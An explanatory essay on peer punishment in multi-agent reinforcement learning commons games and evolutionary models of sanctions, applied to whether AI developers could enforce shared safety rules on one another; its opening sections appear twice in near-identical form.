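# Peer punishment in simulated commons games and the enforcement of rules among AI developers

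## The commons games and the comparison with AI developers

In a commons dilemma, each party gains by taking more of a shared resource, but all lose if everyone does. Fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing pastures are the standard examples. Many real communities manage such resources for generations, although simple economic models predict that self-interested users will ruin them. Part of the explanation seems to be peer sanctioning, in which users impose losses on one another for overuse without any central authority. Since 2017, AI researchers have studied the problem in small video-game worlds, where software agents can punish each other and harvest a resource that collapses if they take too much.

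The companies that build the most advanced AI systems may face a similar dilemma. Each gains by moving faster, but all could lose if everyone does. If they agree on a safety rule and one developer defects by breaking it while its rivals comply, someone has to penalize the defector. Whether we can learn from the games who could do this depends a good deal on how the games work.

The agents in most of these games learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (the mapping from what it observes to what it does) to repeat the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL, several agents do this at once in a shared world, each learning from its own reward without being told the rules of the game. This is harder than training one agent alone because each agent's surroundings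 include the other learners, so an action that once brought a high reward can stop doing so after the others adjust to it.

### Harvest and Cleanup

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) set the standard form of the two most used games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents are tempted to take from a shared resource, while Cleanup is a public-goods dilemma, in which they are tempted to let others provide something everyone enjoys. Five agents play on a grid, and each sees only a 15-by-15-square window around itself. An episode of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps before the world resets.

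In Harvest, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. The chance that an empty square grows a new apple at each step depends on how many apples are within two moves of it along the grid. The chance is 0 with no apples, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more.

If an agent picks one apple from a two-by-two block far from any others, three neighbours remain, so the gap refills with probability 0.05 per step, or after 20 steps on average. If the agent picks a second apple, each gap has two neighbours and takes 50 steps on average to refill. After a third, each gap takes 200 steps. After the fourth, nothing grows back for the rest of the episode, because no apple is left to seed the others. An agent that owned this patch and always left three apples standing would collect about fifty in an episode, compared with four if it stripped the patch.

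A single owner faces no dilemma. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the game, found that an agent alone learns to harvest sustainably. The dilemma arises when several agents share the apples. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) calls the last apple in a patch "endangered". An agent that eats it gets a certain and immediate reward, while one that leaves it gets something only later, and only if every other agent leaves it too.

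In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a river elsewhere on the map. Waste appears in the river with chance 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing when it reaches 40%. Each episode begins with waste at that level, so no one earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning itself earns nothing, and the cleaner has to leave the field while the others stay and eat whatever grows.

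Rule-breaking is easier to identify in Harvest than in Cleanup. An agent breaks the rule in Harvest by taking an apple it should have left, which happens at a specific place and time. In Cleanup, the offence is failing to clean, and seeing an agent in the orchard isn't enough to establish it, because the agent may have cleaned for the last hundred steps and come back to eat.

Settings vary between papers, so comparing raw scores across them is mostly meaningless. Perolat and colleagues used different regrowth chances (0.01 for one or two neighbours, 0.05 for three or four, and 0.1 for five or more). In *SocialJax*, a newer and much faster implementation by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), apples grow in Cleanup only when there are at least three cleaners.

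### Two ways to punish

Agents punish by firing a beam at one another. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, a hit with this "fining beam" takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss takes nothing. The fine-to-cost ratio, which is the target's loss divided by the punisher's, is therefore 50. This is very generous to the punisher, who gives up the value of one apple to wipe out everything a careful owner could harvest from the four-apple patch in a whole episode. Between companies, the same ratio would mean giving up one million dollars to cost an offender fifty million. The ratio also changes with small details of the rules. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same beam but deducts 1 for every shot, so an agent that misses half the time loses 2 per hit and its effective ratio drops to 25.

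The older time-out beam, from Perolat and colleagues, removes any player it hits from the game for 25 steps. It does not directly change either player's reward, but the target loses the apples it would have picked in that time, and the punisher loses any it could have picked while chasing and aiming. The time-out is thus a form of exclusion, and its designers argue that it is the more realistic tool because it acts inside the game and not just on the scores.

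The fine-to-cost ratio of a time-out also depends on circumstances. An agent that was getting one apple every 20 steps from the four-apple patch loses little more than one apple. In a dense orchard it could lose up to 25, since it can pick at most one per step. On a stripped map it loses nothing, so the sanction is weakest where the damage is already done. The cost to the punisher can even be negative, because the apples its absent rival would have eaten are still available. An agent that fires a time-out beam may be enforcing restraint or removing a competitor, and an observer can't tell which from the outside.

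The fining beam assumes that punishing takes little reward from the punisher and a lot from the target, so any success with it has been shown only under that assumption. The time-out beam assumes less about the ratio between these losses but gives agents a selfish reason to fire. Fines can also distort the usual measure of success, the collective return (the sum of all agents' rewards). If a paper counts fines in the collective return, each hit lowers it by 51, so a group can save its orchard and still score badly.

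An agent can fire either beam at any other agent in range, including one that has just left the last apple unpicked.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

To test whether a game with thousands of possible moves is a dilemma, researchers sort whole policies into cooperating and defecting ones and measure what each kind earns in mixed groups. They plot the results in a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis is *x*, the number of *other* players who cooperate. The curve C(*x*) shows what a player earns by cooperating, and D(*x*) shows what it earns by defecting.

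A game with *N* players is a sequential social dilemma if three things hold, here in the notation of Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*:

1. Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: C(*N*−1) > D(0).
2. Cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone among defectors: C(*N*−1) > C(0).
3. Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate, D(*x*) > C(*x*) for small *x*, which the literature calls fear; or when many do, D(*x*) > C(*x*) for large *x*, which it calls greed; or both.

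*OpenSocialJax* provides a recent diagram for a version of Harvest with extra rules about the colour and ripeness of apples. All five players are copies of one language model, GPT-6-Luna. The researchers told some copies to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score, then varied the mix from no cooperators to five. At the left edge of the diagram, where the other four players all defect, a fifth defector earns more than a lone cooperator would. A defector also earns more at the right edge, where the other four all cooperate, and at every point between, so fear and greed both hold. A player who looks only at its own score therefore defects whatever the others do. If all five reason that way, they earn D(0) each, although each would have preferred C(4), the payoff when everyone cooperates. A sanction is meant to lower the defectors' curve until it lies below the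 cooperators' curve.

In the same paper, Cleanup, by contrast, involves greed but not fear, because even a lone cleaner among shirkers gets some apples to grow. An earlier study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), found that greed drives the dilemma for human players of Cleanup as well.

These measured curves depend on which agents serve as cooperators. Hughes and colleagues created cooperators by barring some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. *SocialJax* used agents trained on the group's total reward, and found fear without greed in the open version of Harvest. A player there does better by cooperating if all the others do, but a single defector badly hurts everyone by taking the last apples. When only fear is present, enforcement has to prevent the first defection, because players have no incentive to break mutual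 restraint, whereas greed makes a permanent threat of punishment necessary.

### What would the apples be?

Applying this to AI developers requires counterparts for the resource, the over-harvesting, the beam and the witnesses, and it is not obvious that all four exist.

Among AI developers, the best worked-out candidate for the shared resource is a margin of safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance their systems' capabilities, while a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed, slower pace. There is no danger while both firms stay below the threshold, but once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Racing past the threshold corresponds to over-harvesting, the threshold's rise to regrowth,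 and the disaster to taking the last apple. The risk in the model depends only on the leader's position, so one firm can endanger both.

Public trust is another candidate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry by causing an accident that does to AI what Three Mile Island did to nuclear power. Trust may grow back, but nobody knows how quickly.

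The comparison is imperfect. In Harvest, everyone who suffers when an orchard collapses is a player and has a beam to punish others with. Many of the harms from AI would fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so a developer can do the equivalent of taking the last apple and leave much of the loss to people who aren't players. A developer that expects to win outright may also see AI as a prize rather than a commons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) answers this objection by arguing that a hasty winner faces the same risk of losing control as anyone else, and that no one knows beforehand who will win. I think the strength of this answer depends on how large the risk is.

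## The commons games and the comparison with AI developers

In a commons dilemma, each party gains by taking more of a shared resource, but all lose if everyone does. Fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing pastures are the standard examples. Many communities sustain such resources, although simple economic models predict that self-interested users will ruin them. Part of the explanation seems to be peer sanctioning, in which users impose losses on one another for overuse without a central authority. Since 2017, AI researchers have studied the problem in small video-game worlds, where software agents can punish each other while harvesting a resource that collapses if they take too much.

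The companies that build the most advanced AI systems may face a dilemma with the same structure. Each gains by moving faster, but all could lose if everyone does. Suppose they agree on a safety rule, and a defecting developer breaks it while its rivals keep it. Someone then has to penalize the defector. Whether the games are any guide to who could do that, and with what result, depends a good deal on how the games work.

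In most of these games, the agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (the mapping from what it observes to what it does) to repeat the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, or MARL, several agents do this at once in a shared world, each learning from its own reward. Nobody explains the game to them. This is harder than training one agent alone because each agent's surroundings include the other learners, so a habit that brought reward early in training can stop doing so once the others have adjusted to it.

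### Harvest and Cleanup

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets out two games that later papers often use. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which agents are tempted to take too much from a shared resource, and Cleanup is a public-goods dilemma, in which they are tempted to let others provide something everyone enjoys. Five agents play on a grid, and each sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. An episode of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps before the world resets.

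In Harvest, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. At each step, the chance that an empty square grows a new apple depends on how many apples are within two moves of it along the grid: 0 if there are none, 0.005 for one, 0.02 for two, and 0.05 for three or more.

If an agent picks one apple from a two-by-two block of four, far from any others, three neighbours remain, so the gap refills with probability 0.05 per step, or after 20 steps on average. If the agent picks a second apple before the first regrows, each gap has two neighbours and takes 50 steps on average to refill. With three apples gone, each gap takes 200 steps on average. Once all four are gone, none regrow for the rest of the episode. An agent that had this patch to itself would collect about fifty apples in an episode if it always left three standing, but only four if it stripped the patch.

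Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced the original version of the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* and found that a single agent learns to harvest sustainably. The dilemma arises when more than one agent harvests. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, call the last apple in a patch "endangered". An agent that eats it gets a certain, immediate reward, while an agent that leaves it benefits only later, and only if every other agent leaves it too.

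In Cleanup, players earn rewards by eating apples, which grow in a field fed by a body of water elsewhere on the map. At each step, waste appears in the water with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and they stop growing when it reaches 40%. Each episode begins at that level, so no one earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward in itself, and the cleaner has to leave the field to do it while the others stay and eat whatever grows.

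Cooperation thus means holding back in Harvest and cleaning in Cleanup, and this difference affects enforcement. An agent breaks the rule in Harvest by taking an apple it should have left, at a specific place and time. In Cleanup, an agent breaks the rule by failing to clean, which is harder to identify from where it is standing. An agent in the orchard may be shirking, or it may have cleaned for the last hundred steps and come back to eat.

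Settings vary between papers, so their raw scores are hard to compare. Perolat and colleagues used different regrowth chances (0.01 for one or two neighbours, 0.05 for three or four, 0.1 above that). *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of Cleanup, built to run on modern chips, in which apples grow only if there are at least three cleaners.

### Two ways to punish

Agents punish one another by firing a beam. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, a hit with this "fining beam" reduces the user's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss has no penalty. The designers have therefore set the fine-to-cost ratio, which is the target's loss divided by the punisher's, at 50. This strongly favors the punisher, who loses the value of one apple to take away about as much as a careful harvester could collect from the four-apple patch in a whole episode. Between companies,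 the same ratio would mean giving up one million dollars to cost an offender fifty million. Small changes in the rules also change the ratio. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a charge of 1 for firing the beam, so an agent that misses half the time loses 2 per hit and its effective ratio drops to 25.

The older time-out beam, from Perolat and colleagues, removes any player it hits from the game for 25 steps. It does not directly change either player's reward, but the target loses the apples it would have picked in that time, and the punisher loses those it could have picked while chasing and aiming. The time-out is thus a form of exclusion. Its designers argue that it is the more realistic tool because it acts inside the game and not just on the scores.

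The fine-to-cost ratio of a time-out also depends on circumstances. An agent living off the four-apple patch, at one apple every 20 steps, loses little more than one apple during a 25-step time-out. In a dense orchard it could lose up to 25, since it can pick at most one per step. On a stripped map it loses nothing, so the sanction is weakest after the damage is done. The cost to the punisher can even be negative, because it can eat the apples its absent rival would have taken. An observer therefore can't tell from the time-out beam alone whether an agent is enforcing restraint or removing a competitor.

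The fining beam assumes that punishing takes little from the punisher and a lot from the target, so any success with it is shown only under that assumption. The time-out beam assumes less about the ratio of these losses but gives agents a selfish reason to fire. Fines also affect the usual measure of success, the collective return (the sum of all agents' rewards). If a paper includes fines in this sum, each hit lowers it by 51, so a group can save its orchard and still score badly.

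The games have no rule about whom an agent may target with either beam, so it can fire at any other agent in range, including one that has just left the last apple unpicked.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

Researchers check whether a game with so many possible moves is a dilemma by sorting whole policies into cooperating and defecting ones and measuring what each kind earns in mixed groups. They plot the results in a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis is *x*, the number of *other* players who cooperate. The curve C(*x*) shows what a player earns by cooperating, and D(*x*) shows what it earns by defecting.

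A game with *N* players is a sequential social dilemma if three things hold, here in the notation of Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*:

1. Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: C(*N*−1) > D(0).
2. Cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone among defectors: C(*N*−1) > C(0).
3. Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (D(*x*) > C(*x*) for small *x*, which the literature calls fear), or when many do (D(*x*) > C(*x*) for large *x*, which it calls greed), or both.

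*OpenSocialJax* includes a recent diagram of this kind. Its version of Harvest adds rules about the colour and ripeness of apples, and all five players are copies of one language model, GPT-6-Luna. The researchers told some copies to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score, then varied the number of cooperators from zero to five. A defector earns more than a cooperator when the other four players all defect (the left edge of the diagram), when they all cooperate (the right edge), and at every point between, so fear and greed both hold. A player that cares only about its own score therefore defects whatever the others do. If all five reason that way, the group ends up at the left edge and each player earns D(0), although each would have preferred C(4). A sanction is meant to lower the defectors' curve until it lies below the cooperators' curve.

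In the same paper, Cleanup, by contrast, meets the greed condition but not the fear condition, because a lone cleaner among shirkers at least gets some apples to grow. An earlier study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), also found the greed condition among human players of Cleanup.

The measured curves depend on which agents play the cooperators. Hughes and colleagues created cooperators by barring some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. *SocialJax* instead used agents trained on the group's total reward, and its curves for the open version of Harvest showed fear. A player there does better by cooperating if all the others do, but a single defector badly hurts everyone by taking last apples. Where fear is the only problem, enforcement has to stop the first defection, after which mutual restraint can sustain itself,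 but where there is also greed, the threat of punishment has to be permanent.

### What would the apples be?

Applying the commons games to AI developers requires counterparts for the resource, the over-harvesting, the beam and the witnesses. It is not obvious that all four exist.

The most fully worked-out candidate for the resource is a margin of safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance their capabilities. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed pace slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, and only then, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Racing past the threshold corresponds to over-harvesting, the threshold's rise to regrowth, and the disaster to the loss of the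 last apple. Because the risk depends only on the leader's position, one firm can endanger both.

Public trust is another candidate for the shared resource. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, and compares such an accident to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Trust may grow back, but nobody knows how fast.

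The comparison is imperfect in two respects. In Harvest, everyone who suffers when an orchard collapses is a player with a beam for punishing others. Many potential harms from AI would fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so a developer can take the gains and leave much of the loss to people who were never in the game. A developer that expects to win outright may also see AI as a prize rather than a commons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) answers this objection by arguing that a hasty winner runs the same risk of losing control as anyone else, and that no one knows beforehand who will win. The strength of that answer depends on the size of the risk, and a developer that puts the chance of disaster near zero has little reason to accept it.

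The beam's counterpart among AI developers is harder to identify than that of the apples. Every agent in Harvest starts with the same beam, which can remove a rival for 25 steps, whereas no AI company can remove a rival from the market at will. Developers also do most of their work out of their rivals' sight, which makes violations harder to witness. Perolat and colleagues ran their agents through thousands of episodes and the orchard was restored each time, so agents could learn to punish by living through repeated collapses, which developers cannot do.

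The designers of a game settle much of this in advance. Outside one, a sanction on a defecting developer needs five things.

1. An agreed rule, clear enough that others can recognise a breach. By late 2026 there are several drafts of one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September that companies slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this pacing). That is a Harvest rule: take less. The accord that six US companies signed at the White House on 29 September, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments, is closer to Cleanup. It centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Chores of this kind are easy to do badly,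 and a half-done audit is a less obvious breach than a missing apple.

2. Detection. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a lead before its rival responds. Amodei's remedy is to embed outside evaluators in each company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. Signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December to hire external auditors, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, writes. An auditor can be a witness, but it does not hold a beam.

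3. A lever: some way to impose a loss that the target notices. The White House accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so any lever has to come from elsewhere, for instance from a regulator's fine, a lost contract or a supplier that refuses to sell.

4. Someone willing to pay for using it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that keeps the rule already bears that cost, and punishing a rival would add to it, while others could enjoy the benefit as second-order free riders and spend nothing.

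5. A target that cannot easily hit back. The games build no such protection in, since whoever takes a hit can later return it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that punishing agents have reason to avoid hitting other punishers for fear of retaliation. A developer with money, lawyers, political friends and a product its customers depend on may be the sort of target that others prefer to leave alone.

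## When punishment can sustain a rule, in theory

Sanctions deter a player that expects to lose more from them than it would gain by breaking the rule. How large each sanction has to be depends on how many other players impose one and how often they notice the offence. A small public-goods dilemma is enough to work this out.

Suppose five players have 1 unit each. Each can keep its unit or put it in a common pot, which is tripled and shared equally among all five. A contributed unit becomes 3, and the contributor gets back a fifth of that, or 0.6, so contributing leaves it 0.4 worse off whatever the others do. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 3, and if nobody does, each ends with 1. If only one player defects, it keeps its unit and gets a fifth of 12, for a total of 3.4.

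Now suppose that *k* of the other players are willing to fine a defector *d* each, and that each of them detects a defection with probability *q*. The defector expects to lose *kqd*, so contributing pays when *kqd* > 0.4. The fine that each punisher has to impose must therefore exceed these amounts:

| | Every defection detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four punishers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
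| One punisher | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |

A larger fine can make up for poor detection, but only up to the amount the target owns. The 4-unit fine in the last cell is more than the 3.4 units a lone defector owns, so a single punisher who misses nine defections in ten can't deter anyone who can go bankrupt. In these terms, the White House accord's auditors would raise *q* but not *k* or *d*.

### Who pays for the fine

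Suppose a fine takes 0.15 from the target and costs the punisher 0.05, a fine-to-cost ratio of 3. Four punishers take 0.6 from a defector and three take 0.45, and either amount is enough to deter it. Any one of the four can therefore stop punishing, save 0.05 whenever a fine falls due, and still benefit from a group in which everyone contributes. A player who does this is a second-order free rider. If all four reason this way, no punishers remain. Punishers provide a public good, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out, and cooperators who don't punish can exploit them just as defectors exploit contributors.

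Making every punisher indispensable solves only part of the problem. With fines of 0.12 each, deterring a defector takes four punishers, because four fines total 0.48 and three total only 0.36. A punisher who drops out therefore loses the 0.6 it would have received from the fifth player's contribution. But players decide whether to fine only after the defector has kept its unit. If the group plays only once, paying to fine the defector then gains a punisher nothing, and a defector who knows this has no reason to fear the threat.

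When the threat of punishment works, nobody defects and nobody is fined, so punishers and contributors who would never punish all earn 3. Nothing then rewards the willingness to punish, and it can decline without anyone noticing.

Punishers lose more when their targets retaliate. Wolff, in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, lets retaliation evolve alongside punishment. Punishment can still increase cooperation in that model, but it cannot stabilise full cooperation if players occasionally switch strategies at random.

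### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed one solution, a metanorm, which is a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. If the three remaining players each fine someone 0.15 for not punishing a defector, that player loses 0.45 to save 0.05, so punishing becomes the better choice. But imposing the fines also lowers those three players' payoffs, and each would rather leave it to the other two. Adding a rule against failing to punish non-punishers creates the same problem at the next level, as does every further rule of this kind.

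Axelrod tested the idea in an evolutionary simulation, in which strategies that earn more leave more copies and small random mutations introduce new ones. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt it in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. Each of 20 agents has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. Each opportunity to defect carries a random chance of being seen, and the agent defects if its boldness exceeds that chance. Defecting earns the agent 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent, while punishing takes 2 from the punisher and 9 from the target. With ordinary punishment alone, the norm of cooperation almost always collapses. When Axelrod added metanorm punishment with the same payoffs, the norm held in all five of his runs, each 100 generations long.

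Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm held in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but over many more generations it usually collapsed. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when hardly anyone can see them. An agent that sees a defection and lets it pass is equally unlikely to get caught, so forgiving agents avoid the payoff loss from punishing and spread. Boldness then rises because fewer agents punish defections. When nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on payoffs and drifts at random, sometimes so low that the norm can't recover when somebody finally defects.

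The result is also sensitive to the payoffs. In one round an agent can gain at most 3 by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Dividing the cost and the penalty of metanorm punishment by ten makes the norm collapse quickly. But raising the temptation to defect from 3 to 10 makes the norm hold in almost all runs, because defections remain common enough for others to catch the agents that ignore them.

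Axelrod's model avoids the endless regress by assumption. A single number, vengefulness, sets how readily an agent punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish them, so no agent can punish only defectors. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to survive without this link, and it is hard to see what would create it among companies. A developer might well stop selling to a rival that broke a safety rule, but cutting off every customer that kept buying from the rival would be a much bigger step.

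The threshold of 0.4 is also based on comparing what a player gets with what it could have got, while evolution in the simulation depends on how players do relative to one another. A defector that pays four fines of 0.15 ends with 2.8, less than the 3 it would have had by contributing, but its punishers end with only 2.35. Anyone who copies the top earner in that group will copy the defector unless the fines total more than 1.05. Similarly, a company that cares mainly about its lead over rivals may be deterred only by fines that leave it worse off than its punishers.

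### Punishment can sustain any rule

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, consider players who treat a failure to punish as an offence like any other, including a failure to punish non-punishers. They show that a population of such players can be stable if the penalties are large enough. They also show that this kind of punishment can stabilise any behaviour that disadvantages the player, whether or not it benefits the group.

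The five-player game shows why. Let *x* be a player's cost of following the rule and *c* the cost of fining someone. When everyone else enforces the rule, a player does better by following it if 4*qd* > *x*. A player does better by fining an offender if 3*qd* > *c*, because three players besides the offender are left to fine anyone who fails to do so. Neither condition includes the rule's benefit to the group.

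Suppose the rule is to burn one's unit instead of putting it in the pot, so that *x* = 1. If each fine is 0.3 and players see everything, a player that refuses saves 1 and loses 1.2 in fines, and a player that declines to punish the refuser saves *c* and loses 0.9. All five players burn their units and end with nothing, although each would have kept 1 without the rule. No player can do better by stopping alone. Players obey because others will punish them if they don't, and the others punish for the same reason, so the content of the rule hardly matters.

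The theorem shows that a rule can last once it is common. It doesn't explain how a rule like unit-burning gets started, because a lone enforcer among people who keep their units would have to pay to fine four others and would face them alone. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* presents a later model in which harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's cost to the individual determines whether it evolves. On either result, successful enforcement is no evidence that a rule is worth having. A group of AI developers could in principle hold one another to a useless checklist as firmly as to a good safety test.

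### Repeated play and reputation

If the players expect to meet again, a punisher can recover the cost of a fine through later contributions. Let δ be the chance that there is another round after the current one. A lone punisher has to fine the defector more than 0.4, say 0.42, which costs the punisher 0.14 at a fine-to-cost ratio of 3. If the defector then contributes in every later round, the punisher gains 0.6 in each of them, or 0.6 × δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. When δ is 0.5, the expected gain is 0.6, more than four times the cost.

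So a selfish player can have good reason to punish. But the other three contributors gain the same 0.6 without paying, so each would rather wait for someone else to do it. Henrich and Boyd cite Boyd and Richerson's finding that this kind of punishment may spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency. A few punishers may be enough if their fines are large, but the rule then depends on them.

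Repeated play also allows a sanction that needs no fines, since players can stop contributing after any defection. A defector then gets 3.4 once and 1 in each later round, when it could have had 3 every time. Defecting leaves it worse off whenever δ is above one-sixth, which is a very low threshold. But the sanction hurts every contributor as much as the defector, and a false report of defection triggers it just as a true one does.

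Cooperation isn't the only stable outcome of repeated play. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) analyzes the two-player version, in which copying the partner's last move and always defecting are both equilibria. When no defectors are around, players who always cooperate earn the same as the copiers, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can invade. In experiments, people cooperate more when another round is more likely, according to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017). A developer that believes one breach could win the whole race has little reason to care about later rounds, so its δ is close to zero.

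Reputation could reward the punisher more directly. If others prefer to deal with someone who punished a defector, the extra business only has to be worth more than the 0.05 it cost to impose the fine. But those others have to agree that the punishment was deserved. García and Traulsen compare models in which everyone judges reputations by one fixed norm with a model in which the norms evolve too. Cooperation is high under a suitable fixed norm but collapses when norms can change, because players who behave alike earn the same even if they judge others differently, so the norms drift. As with the time-out beam, onlookers may also doubt that a company is penalising a competitor to uphold the rule.

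Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, explore the alternative hypothesis that many people are predisposed to punish violators even when doing so leaves them worse off than others in their group. If so, some people would enforce rules without getting anything in return. A company's board may not share this predisposition.

### Paying before anyone defects

Punishers can also pay in advance. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* distinguishes peer punishers, who pay to punish an opponent directly, from pool punishers, who put money into a punishment fund beforehand. Paying early addresses the timing problem, because players decide whether to fund enforcement while it can still change what others do.

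*Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) studies such funds in a game much like the one above. Five players can each contribute 1 unit, which is tripled and shared among the other four, so contributors get nothing back from their own unit. Before play, each player can pay 0.7 to support a fund that fines each defector 1.5 per supporter. One supporter is therefore enough to make defecting worse than contributing. Players can also support a fund that fines contributors, or stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1.

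If players can't see which funds exist before they decide whether to contribute, the funds against contributors reduce cooperation by about 6%. If they can see them, the population settles into a stable mix of supporters, who pay for the fund against defectors, and opportunists, who pay nothing and contribute only when that fund exists. The share of opportunists is (0.7/2)^(1/4), or about 77%, so a group of five drawn at random has at least one supporter about 73% of the time.

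The opportunists are second-order free riders, but they don't destroy the fund. As supporters become rarer, an opportunist more often lands in a group with no supporters, where nobody contributes and the opportunist earns nothing. At the stable mix, supporters and opportunists earn the same on average. This works without altruism, but only if the fund is visible and its fines are certain.

*Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) treats the punishment fund itself as a public resource. It also finds that punishment of defectors evolves without any other mechanism that favours cooperation.

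A conditional promise could partly replace a fund. Suppose fines are 0.12 and it takes four punishers to deter the fifth player. If each of the four promises to fine a defector only if the other three do, none of them risks paying for a fine too small to deter anyone, and the whole threat fails if one withdraws. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* describes such coordination as in effect cancelling the advantage of those who don't punish, and cites field research in which people coordinate punishment to keep its cost down. But each punisher could still back out after the defection, when paying no longer helps it, unless a deposit or binding contract held it to its promise.

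### When defectors can punish too

This threshold assumes that punishers fine only defectors. If *j* players fine contributors in the same way, a player earns more by contributing than by defecting only when (*k* − *j*)*qd* > 0.4, so two punishers on each side cancel out. Experimenters have observed such antisocial punishment in people, but for a long time most evolutionary models left it out.

In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) found that punishment can become established, even though punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, if players can opt out of the game. In their model, players who opt out (loners) get a fixed payoff that is higher than what players get when everyone defects but lower than what they get when everyone contributes. Without punishment, the population cycles between the three strategies. Defectors exploit contributors and take over,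 loners then do better than defectors, and once most players are loners, a few contributors can do better still. If contributors can punish defectors, the cycle tends to stop when most players are contributors who punish, and the population spends most of its time in that state.

*The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) kept this set-up but let any type punish any other, which raised the number of strategies from four to 24. Across 100,000 random sets of payoffs, cooperation averaged 34% without punishment, 87% when contributors could punish defectors and no other punishment was allowed, and 34% again with all 24 strategies. In the full set, whichever type was in the majority used punishment to keep out the type that would otherwise replace it. Loners therefore did most of the punishing of contributors. When Rand and Nowak removed the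 option to stand aside, contributors did even worse, and defectors who punished contributors were always the most common type.

Stronger punishment didn't help. In the runs where cooperation exceeded 65%, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all runs.

The strong case this result seems to make against peer punishment depends on the assumption that loners can punish and be punished. García and Traulsen (2025) compared the two models with a third, in which neither is possible. That leaves nine strategies, including defectors who punish contributors. When higher earners reliably attract more imitators, cooperation returns to the level of the original four-strategy model. They give the example of a group hunt, where someone who stayed at home can't tell who shirked and so can't punish them. Among AI developers, the loner would be a company that never signs the safety accord. Such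 a company may well be able to hurt the signatories, for instance by poaching their customers or lobbying against them, so the 24-strategy model would be the closer fit.

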